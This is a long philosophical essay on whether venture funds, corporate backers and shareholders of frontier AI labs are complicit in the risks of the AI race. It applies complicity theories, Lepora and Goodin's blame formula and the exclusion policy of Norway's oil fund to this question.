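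This test works well for Morgen and less well for a venture fund. A fund manager's role is to earn money for clients, which is still possible when a lab is dangerous. Managers who say they invest for the returns therefore describe themselves coherently. Managers who claim to be guardians of safe AI do worse on the test if competition between the labs they back rules out safety. It would be odd if these idealists were complicit but people who never thought about safety were not. Pauer-Studer might answer that a frank profit-seeker doesn't claim to be innocent. But then we need some other reason to call the profit-seeker guilty, and taking part in building dangerous models is a better candidate than an incoherent self-image.

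Venture investors have traditionally claimed to be trusted advisers to the boards of companies they back, but a firm cannot easily play that role at Anthropic while it owns a large stake in OpenAI. This conflict of interest would arise between rivals in any industry, however, even if their products were harmless.

### Owners, lenders and traders

Martin Sandbu, who has written on the moral duties of corporate investors, also thinks that complicity is the right basis for holding them responsible. He rejects the ideas that they are responsible because they profit or because they enable what a company does. There are usually other lenders and investors, so no single one enables much. He makes an exception for the first bank to lend to a borrower who has no alternative. Something similar may apply to Anthropic's earliest backers, since Anjney Midha, one of its investors, says that more than 20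 venture firms turned the company down.

Sandbu thinks that shareholders are generally complicit in what their company does and that creditors generally are not. People can commit themselves in advance to doing whatever someone else decides, as a family might agree to go wherever Rita chooses. If Rita picks the seaside, going there is something the family does, even though the others did not know the destination when they agreed. Sandbu thinks that people who incorporate a business similarly commit themselves to its managers' decisions, and that later shareholders inherit the commitment. A bondholder has made no such commitment and only has a claim to repayment.

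This has some merit, since we do tend to think of a company as acting for its shareholders. But it would understate the responsibility of Karl Rasche, whose bank's loans to the SS businesses paid for slave labour. Sandbu accepts that some bank loans may be more like shares than bonds, and he does not claim that creditors are never responsible. His distinction works better for a saver who buys a company's bonds than for a banker who knows exactly what a loan will pay for.

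Frontier AI labs also fit Sandbu's account less well than ordinary companies do. Outside investors have little say over who runs OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is less natural to say that the directors act on the shareholders' behalf. But having little say may not rule this out, since Rita's family had no vote on the seaside either. The disagreement is about whether investors have agreed to let the lab act for them or have only bought a claim on its profits. We may not need to settle this for funds that bought new shares, because they took part by paying for the work.

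Smith denies that shareholders take part in companies at all. Many hold shares through funds they did not choose, or buy whatever an index contains. Others trade on patterns in prices, or pick a share to balance the rest of a portfolio. She estimates that under a quarter of investors try to evaluate a company's plans. She also argues that, strictly speaking, shareholders own shares with limited rights, not the company itself. Few of them vote, and the company receives no cash when they trade with one another.

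Smith concludes that investors instead take part in the stock market. They are not responsible for what a particular company does, but they must give up gains that came from wrongdoing. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, shareholders who had profited from the banks' misconduct would have owed taxpayers compensation up to the amount they had gained.

Her argument is a strong reason not to treat every shareholder as a member of the company, but it is weak when applied to venture funds, and she never claims that all investors are alike. A venture firm studies a lab's plans before it invests, and much of its money goes directly to the lab. Sound Ventures even raised a new fund specifically for AI. When Spark Capital led a funding round for Anthropic in 2023, Yasmin Razavi, an investor at Spark, joined Anthropic's board. The index-fund comparison is therefore only partly right, because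 an index fund buys a company for being on a list, whereas these firms chose the labs themselves.

Smith proposes instead that investors take part in the stock market, whose goal is to provide an orderly place for buying and selling shares, and that they do their part by trading. But an investor saving for retirement is no more likely to have that goal in mind than the goals of the companies in the portfolio. If, for the reasons Smith gives, ordinary shareholders do not intentionally take part in a company, they probably do not intentionally take part in a market either.

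By Katz's standard for joining in what a company does, a venture fund is closer to a lab's employees than to its customers. Katz imagines a shopper called Carla who buys a dress from a national chain, Big Box, after learning that child slaves made it. The company's employees act together because they share the goal of sourcing goods and selling them at a profit. Carla wants a dress and does not share that goal or buy the dress to further it, so Katz denies that she joins in what the company does. A venture fund does want the lab to sell its models profitably, and it invests for that purpose.

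### Whether the money has to help

Kutz's critics object most to his claim that someone can share responsibility for a harm without helping to cause it. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, holds that accomplices always make a causal contribution through the principal. If somebody lends a burglar tools and the burglar uses them, the lender is complicit, even if the burglar could have got in without them. If the tools don't help, the lender has only attempted to be an accomplice. That may also be wrong, but Gardner considers it a different wrong.

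The Swedish philosopher Björn Petersson thinks Kutz's Dresden example does not show that someone can be responsible for an outcome without having any causal role in it. Even if the same number of people would have died without a certain plane, its crew may still have caused some of the suffering, because their bombs affected how and when the city burned. The example shows only that someone can be responsible for an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens.

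Katz makes the same distinction with a vote. If a motion needs three votes to pass and four people vote for it, no single vote was necessary, but each helped pass it. Funding rounds can work the same way. Suppose a lab needs $20 billion to build a data centre and investors give it $25 billion. No fund that put in $1 billion was necessary, but each belongs to the group that paid for the data centre.

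So the argument that others would have filled the round does little to excuse a fund. Gardner considers an arms dealer who says that if he doesn't sell the weapons, somebody else will. Gardner replies that the dealer still has to justify his own sales. He could justify them by the worse sales he prevented only if he made his own to prevent them, and a dealer who offers this excuse is plainly not in business for that reason. Most venture funds don't invest to keep out less scrupulous investors either, and a firm that invested because it could not bear to miss both labs cannot claim afterwards that it did.

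For funds that bought new shares, then, Kutz and his critics reach the same result for different reasons. They disagree about investors whose money never reached a lab. A fund might sign up for a round and be turned away at the last minute because the lab has raised enough. If all that matters is that the fund intended to do its part, it seems as much a participant as the investors whose money the lab accepted. On Gardner's view it has only tried to become complicit, and that seems right. We may think less of the fund for trying, but it had no part in anything the lab went on to build.

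The critics' view is also a better fit for investors who bought their shares from existing shareholders. Some of the 95 investors may have bought all their shares this way. They may want the labs to build powerful models as much as Spark Capital does, but Spark's money went to Anthropic and theirs went to the sellers. Their purchases helped the labs only indirectly, by supporting the share price and making it easier to reward staff with shares. If intending to take part were enough for complicity, it would be hard to explain why this difference matters so much. Kutz can place these buyers nearer the edge of the group, but the obvious reason for doing so is that they contributed less.

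Even if complicity requires a causal contribution, blame need not be proportional to the size of that contribution. Petersson notes that a person's intentions and knowledge can make them highly blameworthy for a small contribution. Katz is more cautious, and doubts that a tiny contribution to a wrong that would happen anyway is usually enough to make a purchase wrong, all things considered. A fund that supplies hundreds of millions of dollars makes a larger contribution than Carla does.

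### Dangers that no single lab creates

Part of the danger from AI may come from competition between labs, as each cuts corners on safety for fear that another will pull ahead. No group sets out to produce that danger. OpenAI and Anthropic are each trying to beat the other, so they are not acting together. A fund that backs both is taking part in two separate projects, and Kutz's principle is hard to apply to their combined effects.

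Kutz runs into the same difficulty with pollution. Motorists do not drive in order to warm the climate, and he accepts that they are not participants in a collective act of polluting, so his main principle does not cover them. He discusses such cases as complicity without participation, which suggests that he would still hold motorists accountable to some degree.

Lawson proposes that people are accountable for a collective harm if they knowingly contribute to it, whether or not anyone intends it. Motorists who know what their exhaust does would share responsibility for climate change. Likewise, a fund that knows its money is helping two labs race would share responsibility for the dangers of the race, even though neither the fund nor the labs wanted those dangers.

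A fund that invests in two rival labs can plausibly share blame for the risks their race creates, even if the labs aren't working together, just as someone who sells petrol to two feuding arsonists shares blame for the street they burn. Such a fund is also likely to know more about the race than most people do, since it has had reason to study both competitors.

Lawson's principle also covers many other people. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot and an electrician who wires a data centre may both know that they are contributing to the race. Lawson tries to separate major from minor contributors by asking how far people's work forces them to treat the group's goal as their own. This test sensibly distinguishes a lab's chief executive from its electrician, but it works less well for the fund, which has backed two companies with opposed goals and can treat either one's defeat as an acceptable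 loss. The amount of money each supplies distinguishes the fund from the subscriber more clearly.

Lawson's account also contains a tension. His principle applies to people who knowingly contribute to a harm, yet he blames them whether or not they causally contribute to it. It is hard to know that you are contributing to something if you are not. Petersson objects that when no organised group is behind a harm, we cannot identify the responsible people by membership or a common plan, so we have to start from the harm and ask who helped to cause it. In his example, fishermen with no common project destroyed the cod stocks off Newfoundland by overfishing. The stocks would have collapsed even with one trawler fewer, but the people to hold responsible are still those who caught the fish.

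With that correction, Lawson's principle fits the funds well. A venture fund that bought new shares in both labs, knowing they were racing and that the race was dangerous, helped to cause the danger and is complicit in it if the labs do wrong by racing. But the principle requires knowledge, and Lawson does not blame people for what they merely ought to have known. A fund manager who sincerely believes the danger is negligible would therefore not be complicit under the principle, even if that belief came from never having investigated it.

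## Grading the backers of one lab, from first investors to share buyers

Kutz's theory is better at identifying who took part in a wrong than at working out how much each of them is to blame. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a formula for working out degrees of blame. The book opens in a poor, war-torn country, where a young soldier asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and then wondered whether her answer had made her complicit.

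Anthropic is a good company to try the formula on because its backers range from a few rich people who paid for its first year to members of the public who bought a handful of shares in November 2026.

### Five years of fundraising

On 28 May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced a first funding round of $124 million, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested. The company planned to spend the money on making large AI systems more reliable and easier to understand and steer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also spoke of building "more capable" systems, but expected to focus on research at first.

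Anthropic had about 40 staff when it raised another $580 million in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led that round. FTX collapsed later the same year, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. In 2024 FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold its stake in Anthropic, roughly 8% of the company, to institutional investors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives a reported price of $884 million, which may cover only part of the stake.

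Big companies soon replaced individuals as the main source of money. Amazon began investing in 2023 and put in about $8 billion in instalments, according to Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026). In late 2025, Microsoft committed $5 billion and Nvidia committed $10 billion. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion more, $30 billion of it only if Anthropic reached certain milestones.

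The venture rounds grew as well. Iconiq has put in more than $6 billion and Lightspeed more than $3.5 billion, while Sequoia's $3 billion bought only about 1% of Anthropic, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO prices today as early VCs line up 10x returns* (2026). Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion by June 2026. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) puts the capital Anthropic had used before going public at $126.8 billion, about a thousand times the size of the first round.

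Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but charged $83, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). It set aside up to a fifth of the shares for ordinary members of the public, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives a first-day closing price of $97.17. Anyone who bought at that price paid about $14 a share more than buyers in the IPO, and Anthropic received none of it.

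### Who has a case to answer

On Lepora and Goodin's account, people are complicit if they voluntarily contribute to someone else's wrong, knowing both that they are contributing and that it is wrong. Ignorance is no defence if they could and should have known. They can be complicit without wanting the wrong to happen or joining in. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door, for example, contributes to the troop's project without becoming part of the troop. So we can skip the question of whether shareholders are members of a company, which Kutz and Sandbu struggled with, and ask what effect their money had.

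Lepora and Goodin defend the low threshold with the case of a wife who wants to drug her husband so that he sleeps through her affair. A doctor who knows her plan prescribes the pills for a huge fee. He doesn't share her purpose at all, since he would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another, but he is clearly complicit. An investor who would be just as happy if a lab made its money from harmless products is in a similar position. In *Response to ‘On Complicity and Compromise’* (2017), Philippe Calain calls it perhaps controversial to leave shared purpose out of the definition, but finds the case for doing so convincing. The loans to the SS businesses support his view, since Karl Rasche could be blamed for lending without anyone having to show that he wanted prisoners enslaved.

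Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, prefers this account to Kutz's because Kutz's makes people answerable for too much. In her example, Manu knows that his workmates want to play rugby in the park, so he clears some picnickers off the grass by shouting, kicking their plates and spitting in their salad. Kutz's principle seems to make the rugby players answerable for the spitting, because Manu did it for their game. By the same reasoning, every Anthropic shareholder would answer for whatever any other shareholder did to help the company. Lepora and Goodin would hold each shareholder answerable only for their own contribution.

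### The four factors

A backer with a case to answer may deserve a lot of blame or hardly any. Lepora and Goodin grade blame by four factors: how bad the principal's wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for contributing, how large the contribution is, and how far the contributor shares the principal's purpose.

The badness factor (BF) measures how bad a wrong is, not how guilty the wrongdoer is. Suppose Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim has done the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame, because Jim acted under duress. Likewise, if a lab's managers honestly misjudge how dangerous their models are, their mistake might excuse them, but it would not excuse an investor who knew better.

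The responsibility factor, RF, depends on three conditions: the contribution was voluntary, the contributor knew about contributing, and the contributor knew that the principal was doing wrong. If any of the three is missing, RF is zero and so is the blame. If an FTX customer's deposit ended up in Anthropic without the customer's knowledge, the customer contributed to the lab but bears no blame. A fund manager who never looked into the danger from AI has a weaker defense. Lawson would excuse the manager for not knowing, but Lepora and Goodin take into account what people should have taken the time to find out. A firm that invests $3 billion has more reason to take that time than someone buying ten shares.

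The contribution factor, CF, is the most complicated of the four. Its main component is centrality. To define it, Lepora and Goodin imagine all the ways the wrong might come about and weight each by its probability. A contribution's centrality is the share of the total probability that belongs to the ways in which the contribution is necessary. Suppose a lab might come to endanger people in various ways, and in 40% of them, by probability, it would have run out of money without a certain investor. In the other 60%, someone else would have replaced the investor. The investor's centrality is then 0.4, though the size of the contribution matters too.

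Lepora and Goodin call a contribution "definitely essential" if it is necessary in every case and "potentially essential" if it is necessary only in some. A back-up assassin is potentially essential even if the first assassin's shot kills the victim, because the first gun might have jammed. Since Lepora and Goodin judge contributions by what people could expect beforehand, the banks behind OpenAI's unused credit line would count as contributors in the same way as the back-up assassin.

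The rest of CF covers the contribution's proximity to the wrong, its reversibility and its timing. Proximity depends on how many further choices and accidents stand between the contribution and the wrong. Money that a lab spends on next year's model is closer to any disaster that model causes than money it spent on salaries in 2021. A contribution also counts for more if it is irreversible, as when a lab has spent an investor's cash on chips. Timing matters because support given after a wrong cannot have caused it but can encourage the next one, as when a backer applauds a reckless release. *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017), Lepora and Goodin's later summary of their book, also mentions how often someone contributes. Sequoia, Iconiq and Lightspeed planned to buy more Anthropic shares at the flotation, according to Dina.

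Planning role separates plan-makers, who help make the plan, from plan-takers, who accept it as it is. An investor who helps a young lab decide how fast to grow is a plan-maker, while someone who reads the prospectus and buys shares is a plan-taker. Responsiveness means adjusting one's own conduct as the plan unfolds. Google's promise to pay $30 billion if the lab reaches milestones is a clear example, because each payment would depend on the lab's progress.

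The last factor, shared purpose (SP), comes in degrees. A backer may want some of what the lab wants, want it only weakly, or want it without acting for the sake of it.

The book introduces blame as a function of these four factors, and Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* (2018) writes out the arithmetic:

blame = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

The result is blame for a pro tanto wrong, so a high score can still belong to someone who did the right thing overall.

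### Three investors compared

The numbers below are invented and run from 0 to 1. BF is 0.8 for all three investors because they have backed the same lab.

| Financier | RF | CF | SP | RF × BF × CF | RF × SP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round investor | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.448 | 0.080 | 0.528 |
| Flotation buyer | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.112 | 0 | 0.112 |
| Later buyer of existing shares | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.011 |

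The first-round investor gets a high CF on the assumption that the lab might never have got going without that money. Its shared purpose (SP) is 0.1 because it wants the lab to build powerful models, though perhaps for the sake of safety. The flotation buyer is a large fund that pays the lab directly, when plenty of others would do the same. The later buyer pays another investor and helps the lab only by supporting the share price. Both buyers get an SP of zero on the assumption that they want a return and don't care how the lab earns it. This is generous to anyone who bought shares hoping that the lab would win the race.

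CF determines nearly all of the ranking. The flotation buyer scores ten times as much as the later buyer because the flotation buyer's CF is ten times as large and everything else is equal. The first investor scores almost five times as much as the flotation buyer, and would still score four times as much without any shared purpose. Changing BF raises or lowers every score but doesn't change the order.

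RF matters less than it might seem. The table gives the first investor the higher RF for having studied the company closely, but one could argue that the flotation buyer's should be higher. In 2021 Anthropic described itself as a small research company, and nobody could be sure what it would become, whereas a flotation buyer could read the company's own warnings. If we cut the first investor's RF to 0.5 and raise the flotation buyer's to 0.9, the first investor still scores much higher, at 0.33 against 0.144.

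CF is also the factor the formula specifies least. It has half a dozen components and no rule for combining them. Lepora and Goodin acknowledge that several of them may interact. Some also seem to measure the same thing. For example, Lepora and Goodin include proximity because a distant contribution is less certain to lead to the wrong, but centrality already takes account of how likely each path is.

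Proximity faces another objection if it is measured by the number of other people's free choices between the investor and the harm. *Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action* compares two cases in which Stringer brings about Mouzone's death. In one he shoots Mouzone himself, and in the other he works through Omar, who kills Mouzone freely. The paper argues that Omar's free choice does not in itself make Stringer less to blame. That seems right for someone who means to kill. But investors don't intend a catastrophe, so their uncertainty about what a lab will do with their money is a better excuse than Stringer's uncertainty about what Omar will do.

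### Whether early money is essential or merely early

The first investor's CF of 0.7 needs defending, because an investor can be first without being necessary. Anjney Midha recalls that more than 20 venture firms turned Anthropic down, which suggests that early backers were hard to replace. A company with 40 staff and little to sell also depends on its investors much more than one with $33 billion of revenue in nine months.

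Lepora and Goodin's study of the Rwandan refugee camps gives some support to the idea that early contributions matter more. After the genocide of 1994, the soldiers who had carried it out fled to neighbouring countries along with over two million other people. The soldiers took control of the refugee camps there and used the refugees as human shields. Lepora and Goodin consider the early step of setting up the camps without separating soldiers from civilians definitely essential to this abuse, because it was practically impossible to separate them afterwards. Aid groups that later brought food were potentially essential at most, because their supplies contributed to the abuse only if the soldiers stole them and might have needed them.

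The first investors in a lab resemble the people who set up the camps if their decision determined what came later. But the $124 million Anthropic raised in its first round could not have built a frontier model, and the company would probably never have built one without the billions that Amazon and Google supplied. The first round and a later one can both be essential. Tallinn was also investing alongside people rich enough to pay for the whole first round themselves. Several of the founders had worked on GPT-3, one of OpenAI's early large models, so they might have found other backers within a few months.

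The first investor would score higher than the flotation buyer even if the first investor's money were much less essential than assumed. With the other numbers unchanged, the first investor's CF would have to fall from 0.7 to 0.05 before the two scores were equal. But the cloud companies might score higher than both. Amazon and Google have invested repeatedly, supply the computing power that Anthropic runs on and sell its models. Their contributions are large and close to the conduct that critics object to. So later investors are not necessarily less to blame than earlier ones.

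### Ten shares in the flotation

A CF of 0.2 is plausible for a flotation buyer only if that buyer is a very large fund. The flotation investors together supplied several hundred times as much money as the first round, but someone who bought ten shares paid $830, roughly a hundred-millionth of the total.

That buyer also made no difference to how many shares Anthropic sold, because the company had fixed the number and someone else would have taken the ten shares. Lawford-Smith describes a similar problem with shops. If a shop reorders T-shirts only after selling a hundred, most customers do not trigger an order, but one of them does. In the flotation, orders could change the price. A ten-share order had only a minute chance of raising it by a dollar per share, but that rise would have brought in roughly $1 billion more. So such an order can be potentially essential even with a CF very close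 to zero.

Brock (2016), in *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, applies the formula to people who buy goods made in sweatshops. No single purchase is central to the exploitation, and most shoppers would rather have nothing to do with it. Brock still thinks their purchases are often culpable, especially if workers risk permanent injury, because the shoppers buy freely and ought to know about the conditions. A small shareholder in a dangerous lab would probably do no better by this standard. Brock adds that a complete judgment has to consider the alternatives, and the shareholder has less of an excuse here than the shopper, since it is much easier to invest in a company other than Anthropic than to find a phone that nobody made under bad conditions.

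### What happens when the factors are multiplied

Brock quotes an example from the book that helps explain such harsh results. A postman who delivers mail for the Nazis contributes very little to the Holocaust. But Lepora and Goodin multiply his contribution by the badness of the wrong, and the Holocaust was so bad that he may still deserve considerable blame.

The example works only if badness has no upper limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, multiplying by badness can only make a small contribution smaller, so the postman gets almost no blame. If badness can run into the millions, the first half of the formula becomes huge, while the second half, RF × SP, stays below 1 because it doesn't include badness. A postman who longed for the extermination of the Jews would then score almost the same as one who hated it. Leaving badness out of the second half also means that wanting a massacre adds no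 more blame than wanting a burglary. The choice of scale determines how much purpose matters, but the formula doesn't specify one.

Multiplying makes sense for responsibility. A bank clerk who opens the vault at gunpoint has an RF of zero and deserves no blame, however much the robbers stole. But nobody can estimate these factors as precisely as the decimals in the table suggest. The book's abstract calls the formula a "decision heuristic", which is more modest than calling it a measurement. A reviewer in *Ethics & International Affairs* (2013) found the framework "a bit clunky" but thought it would help people think through hard choices. The formula does help here, as long as we use it to find out which disagreements affect the ranking.

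Even a good formula is of little use to people who cannot find out the values it needs. Shue (2017), in *Complicity and torture*, raises this kind of problem for another of the book's cases, a doctor who treats a torture victim at the victim's request. Shue accepts that it can be right to contribute to a wrong to reduce it, but doubts that a doctor in a torture chamber could tell whether treatment would reduce the wrong. Torture of the kind the CIA developed aims to break down the victim's mind, so the victim's requests may not express what he really wants. The interrogators would also stop any one doctor from getting to know a victim, and would control whatever the doctor did.

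Lepora and Goodin replied in *On complicity and compromise: a reply* (2016) that Shue may be right about the victim's state of mind, but this doesn't solve the doctor's problem. A doctor who ignores the request abandons the victim. Refusing on the ground that the victim can no longer decide anything might even reinforce the torturers' message that he is helpless. This answers Shue's first point better than his third, because a doctor who cannot act independently may be unable to help, whatever the victim wants. Investors have far more freedom, since they can usually decline to invest while they find out more, and nobody suffers because they waited.

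### Blame for wanting without helping

The second half of the formula also leaves out the contribution. Someone who loves the AI race, thinks safety precautions are for cowards and buys a few existing shares out of enthusiasm might have an RF of 0.7, a CF of 0.02 and an SP of 0.6. This enthusiast would score 0.431, almost entirely because of what they want. That is nearly four times the score of a fund that paid Anthropic directly in the flotation, and not far below that of the first investor.

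In Reagle's reading of the account, someone whose CF is zero is not complicit at all. The strange result is that an enthusiast who only cheers for the lab is not complicit, but becomes almost as guilty as its founding investor by buying a single share.

Lepora and Goodin could defend the second half with a different case. A mob is collecting money to pay for a lynching, and a man gives a penny because he wants the victim dead. His penny hardly matters, but he deserves a great deal of blame, and multiplying purpose by contribution would assign him almost none. Still, his hatred seems to be what is so bad about him, and it would be just as bad if he had given nothing. That is a reason to blame him for his hatred separately from his share of the lynching.

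Collins and de Haan argue in *Interconnected Blameworthiness* that shared intentions increase the number of things someone deserves blame for, which they distinguish from how much blame the person deserves. On this view, a first investor who planned Anthropic's future with its founders might deserve blame for more of what the founders went on to do than the enthusiast, who planned nothing with anybody.

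For investors in AI labs, it seems best to rank contributions by the first half of the formula and judge motives separately. This leaves the three investors in the table in the same order. The enthusiast gave the lab almost nothing, and so rightly drops to the level of any other later buyer.

### Whether selling takes the money back

Reversibility is one of the components of CF. Selling shares takes no money back from the lab, so someone who bought Anthropic shares in the flotation did not make a more reversible contribution than a venture fund that had to hold its stake for years, even though listed shares are easy to sell.

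FTX's stake in Anthropic illustrates this. When the administrators sold the stake in 2024, the cash went to the bankrupt exchange for its creditors. Anthropic had received $580 million for it two years earlier and did not have to return any of that money, so the sale did not reduce Bankman-Fried's contribution. The institutions that bought the stake became large shareholders in Anthropic while giving it almost nothing.

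A seller may still stop contributing in other ways, for example by no longer voting with the managers or joining the next funding round. An investor can also withhold money it has promised but not yet paid, if the contract allows it. When Nolan was writing in June 2026, Amazon had committed to invest up to $20 billion more in Anthropic. Amazon could reduce its contribution more by withholding whatever remained of that money than by selling every share it owned.

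## Nuclear weapons makers and complicity in a risk

No AI lab has caused a catastrophe, so anyone who blames a lab's backers today is blaming them for a risk. Norway has dealt with a similar problem for more than twenty years. Its state oil fund owns part of more than 7,000 companies, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The fund refuses to invest in companies that make key parts of nuclear weapons, although nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

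### How Norway reasoned about complicity

A committee chaired by the Norwegian professor Hans Petter Graver proposed ethical rules for the fund in June 2003. In the Norwegian government's *The Petroleum Fund*, the committee conceded that a company rarely needs any particular investor's money to do wrong, because trading in its shares and bonds doesn't directly affect its cash. But the committee thought the fund could still be complicit, arguing that someone who holds a door open for a bank robber is an accomplice even if the robber could easily have got out without help.

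The committee did not think that benefiting from a wrong is enough to make someone complicit in it. A robber's children are not accomplices, although his crimes pay for their upbringing, and neither is a salesman who sells more burglar alarms when there are more burglaries. The committee treated an investor differently because the fund invests in order to earn returns from the company, forms a lasting connection with it, and is free to put its money elsewhere.

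The comparison with the robber is too weak to support the committee's position, because holding the door helps the robber a little, while buying second-hand shares hardly helps the company at all. On Gardner's view, it is therefore doubtful that the fund is an accomplice. The committee's reasons depend more on the fund's relationship to the company than on any help the fund gives, so they are closer to Sandbu's view that shareholders are complicit because the company acts for them. But Sandbu generally excuses creditors, whereas the committee wanted the fund to treat a company's bonds like its shares.

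The committee also refused to use the fund to punish companies. It wanted the fund to sell its shares in a company only to avoid contributing to future wrongs, so a company with a terrible record could stay in the portfolio if it had stopped behaving badly. Since a company's future conduct is uncertain, the committee wanted the fund to rely on forecasts and probabilities. The more serious the possible wrong, the more carefully the committee wanted the fund to investigate, and the fund could sell as a precaution.

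The Norwegian government (2004) adopted this approach in guidelines issued the following year. They told the fund to avoid investments with an "unacceptable risk" of contributing to unethical conduct, such as gross violations of human rights or severe environmental damage. A five-member Council on Ethics would investigate companies and recommend which to exclude. The Ministry of Finance made the decisions at first, and Norges Bank, the central bank that runs the fund, later took over. Until 2025, the bank considered how likely future violations were, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norway Pension Giant's 'Ethical' Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament*.

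This test was designed for uncertainty about what a company will do. For example, a mining company might or might not use forced labour next year, but if it does, people will certainly suffer. With an AI lab, we already know that it is building powerful models, but we don't know whether anybody will be hurt.

Norway's 2004 guidelines require the fund to exclude nuclear weapons makers under a rule against weapons whose "normal use" violates fundamental humanitarian principles. The Council does not have to estimate how likely anyone is to fire them. A defender of these weapons could object that their normal use is to deter an attack, so the rule makes sense only if "use" means setting one off. The Graver committee relied mainly on Norwegian policy, which bans nuclear weapons from the country in peacetime and supports disarmament. The committee acknowledged that some people think the weapons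 are defensible if they protect important values. The rule is therefore a precedent for refusing to finance a possible catastrophe, but it doesn't explain why a danger that has not led to harm should make anyone complicit.

### BAE's missiles

A nuclear missile has hundreds of specially made parts. The Graver committee worried that if every company making one were considered complicit, "almost everyone" would be contributing and the idea of complicity would lose its force. It saw no point in excluding a company that makes screws, and suggested that the fund exclude only makers of key components.

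The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation on exclusion* (2005) named seven companies, including Boeing, Honeywell and the British arms maker BAE Systems. BAE owned 37.5% of MBDA, a joint venture that was building a nuclear missile for the French armed forces. The Council did not know whether BAE itself worked on the missile, but it considered part-ownership of the joint venture enough to recommend exclusion. The Council says that in 2012 it recommended lifting BAE's exclusion.

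Three years later, BAE signed an eight-year contract with the American authorities to maintain and upgrade Trident and Minuteman III missiles, whose only function is to carry nuclear warheads. Norway's fund then owned 1.76% of BAE, worth about 3.7 billion kroner. According to the Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude BAE Systems plc from the Government Pension Fund Global* (2016), BAE said in its defence that it had no responsibility for designing any upgrades. But BAE was responsible for systems engineering, which means coordinating the production of a complex product. The Council concluded that a company with that job plays a key role even if others design the parts. Norges Bank announced BAE's exclusion in January 2018, nearly two years after the Council recommended it.

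The Council's reasoning resembles Lepora and Goodin's idea of centrality, since a company that coordinates a missile programme is much harder to replace than one that makes screws. However, the Council assessed BAE's contribution to the missiles, not the fund's contribution to BAE. If the fund had bought its shares from other investors, it had given BAE almost nothing. By Lepora and Goodin's formula, the fund would then score about as low as someone who bought Anthropic shares after the flotation.

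The rule also applies regardless of how much of a company's business is nuclear. Boeing says that less than 1% of its revenue in 2025 came from programmes that support nuclear components, so most of what its shareholders own has nothing to do with the bomb. The same isn't true for an investor in a frontier AI lab, because building more capable models is the lab's main business.

At first the Council allowed products with both nuclear and conventional uses, such as submarines that can carry either kind of weapon. A 2021 revision removed this exception for submarines and other delivery systems, according to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. In 2024 Norges Bank excluded the Indian company Larsen & Toubro for helping to build India's strategic submarines.

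### When the companies are too big to sell

In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, whose bulldozers were being used in the war in Gaza. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said the Council planned to look next at technology companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. A United Nations investigator had reported that all three supplied the Israeli government with cloud and AI services, and nobody was proposing to exclude them because AI might cause a global catastrophe.

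Stoltenberg feared that the Council's advice would force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest companies. The seven biggest American technology companies made up more than 15% of its shareholdings, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules* (2025). Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) estimated that up to $230 billion of technology holdings were at risk of being sold. The fund pays for about a quarter of Norway's annual budget, and Stoltenberg said that selling would undermine its purpose as a broad global investor. In November parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend the exclusion process, according to European Pensions' *Norway's parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*.

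Arild Hermstad, the leader of Norway's Greens, complained that a big enough company could now do whatever it liked. NYU Stern's *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* makes the same criticism, which seems fair. The prospect of a heavy loss from selling might justify keeping the shares, but it would not make the fund less complicit. The fund sold Caterpillar because of how people used its bulldozers, and a cloud company that helped with something equally bad would be just as guilty, even if it were worth fifty times as much.

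Under interim rules, the Council still looks for companies that meet the old criteria, but it can no longer recommend excluding them. It sends confidential risk assessments to Norges Bank instead. The bank can talk to a company, vote at its meetings or sell its shares as an ordinary investment decision. Companies that the fund had already excluded, including several arms makers, remain excluded.

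In October 2026 a committee chaired by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, proposed permanent rules. The bank would normally try to influence a company before excluding it, and the Council would assess companies without recommending what action to take. *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026) reports that the committee would also let economic considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases. The fund could again invest in nuclear weapons makers based in the United States, Britain and France, the allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. The government will consult on these proposals before it puts forward its own.

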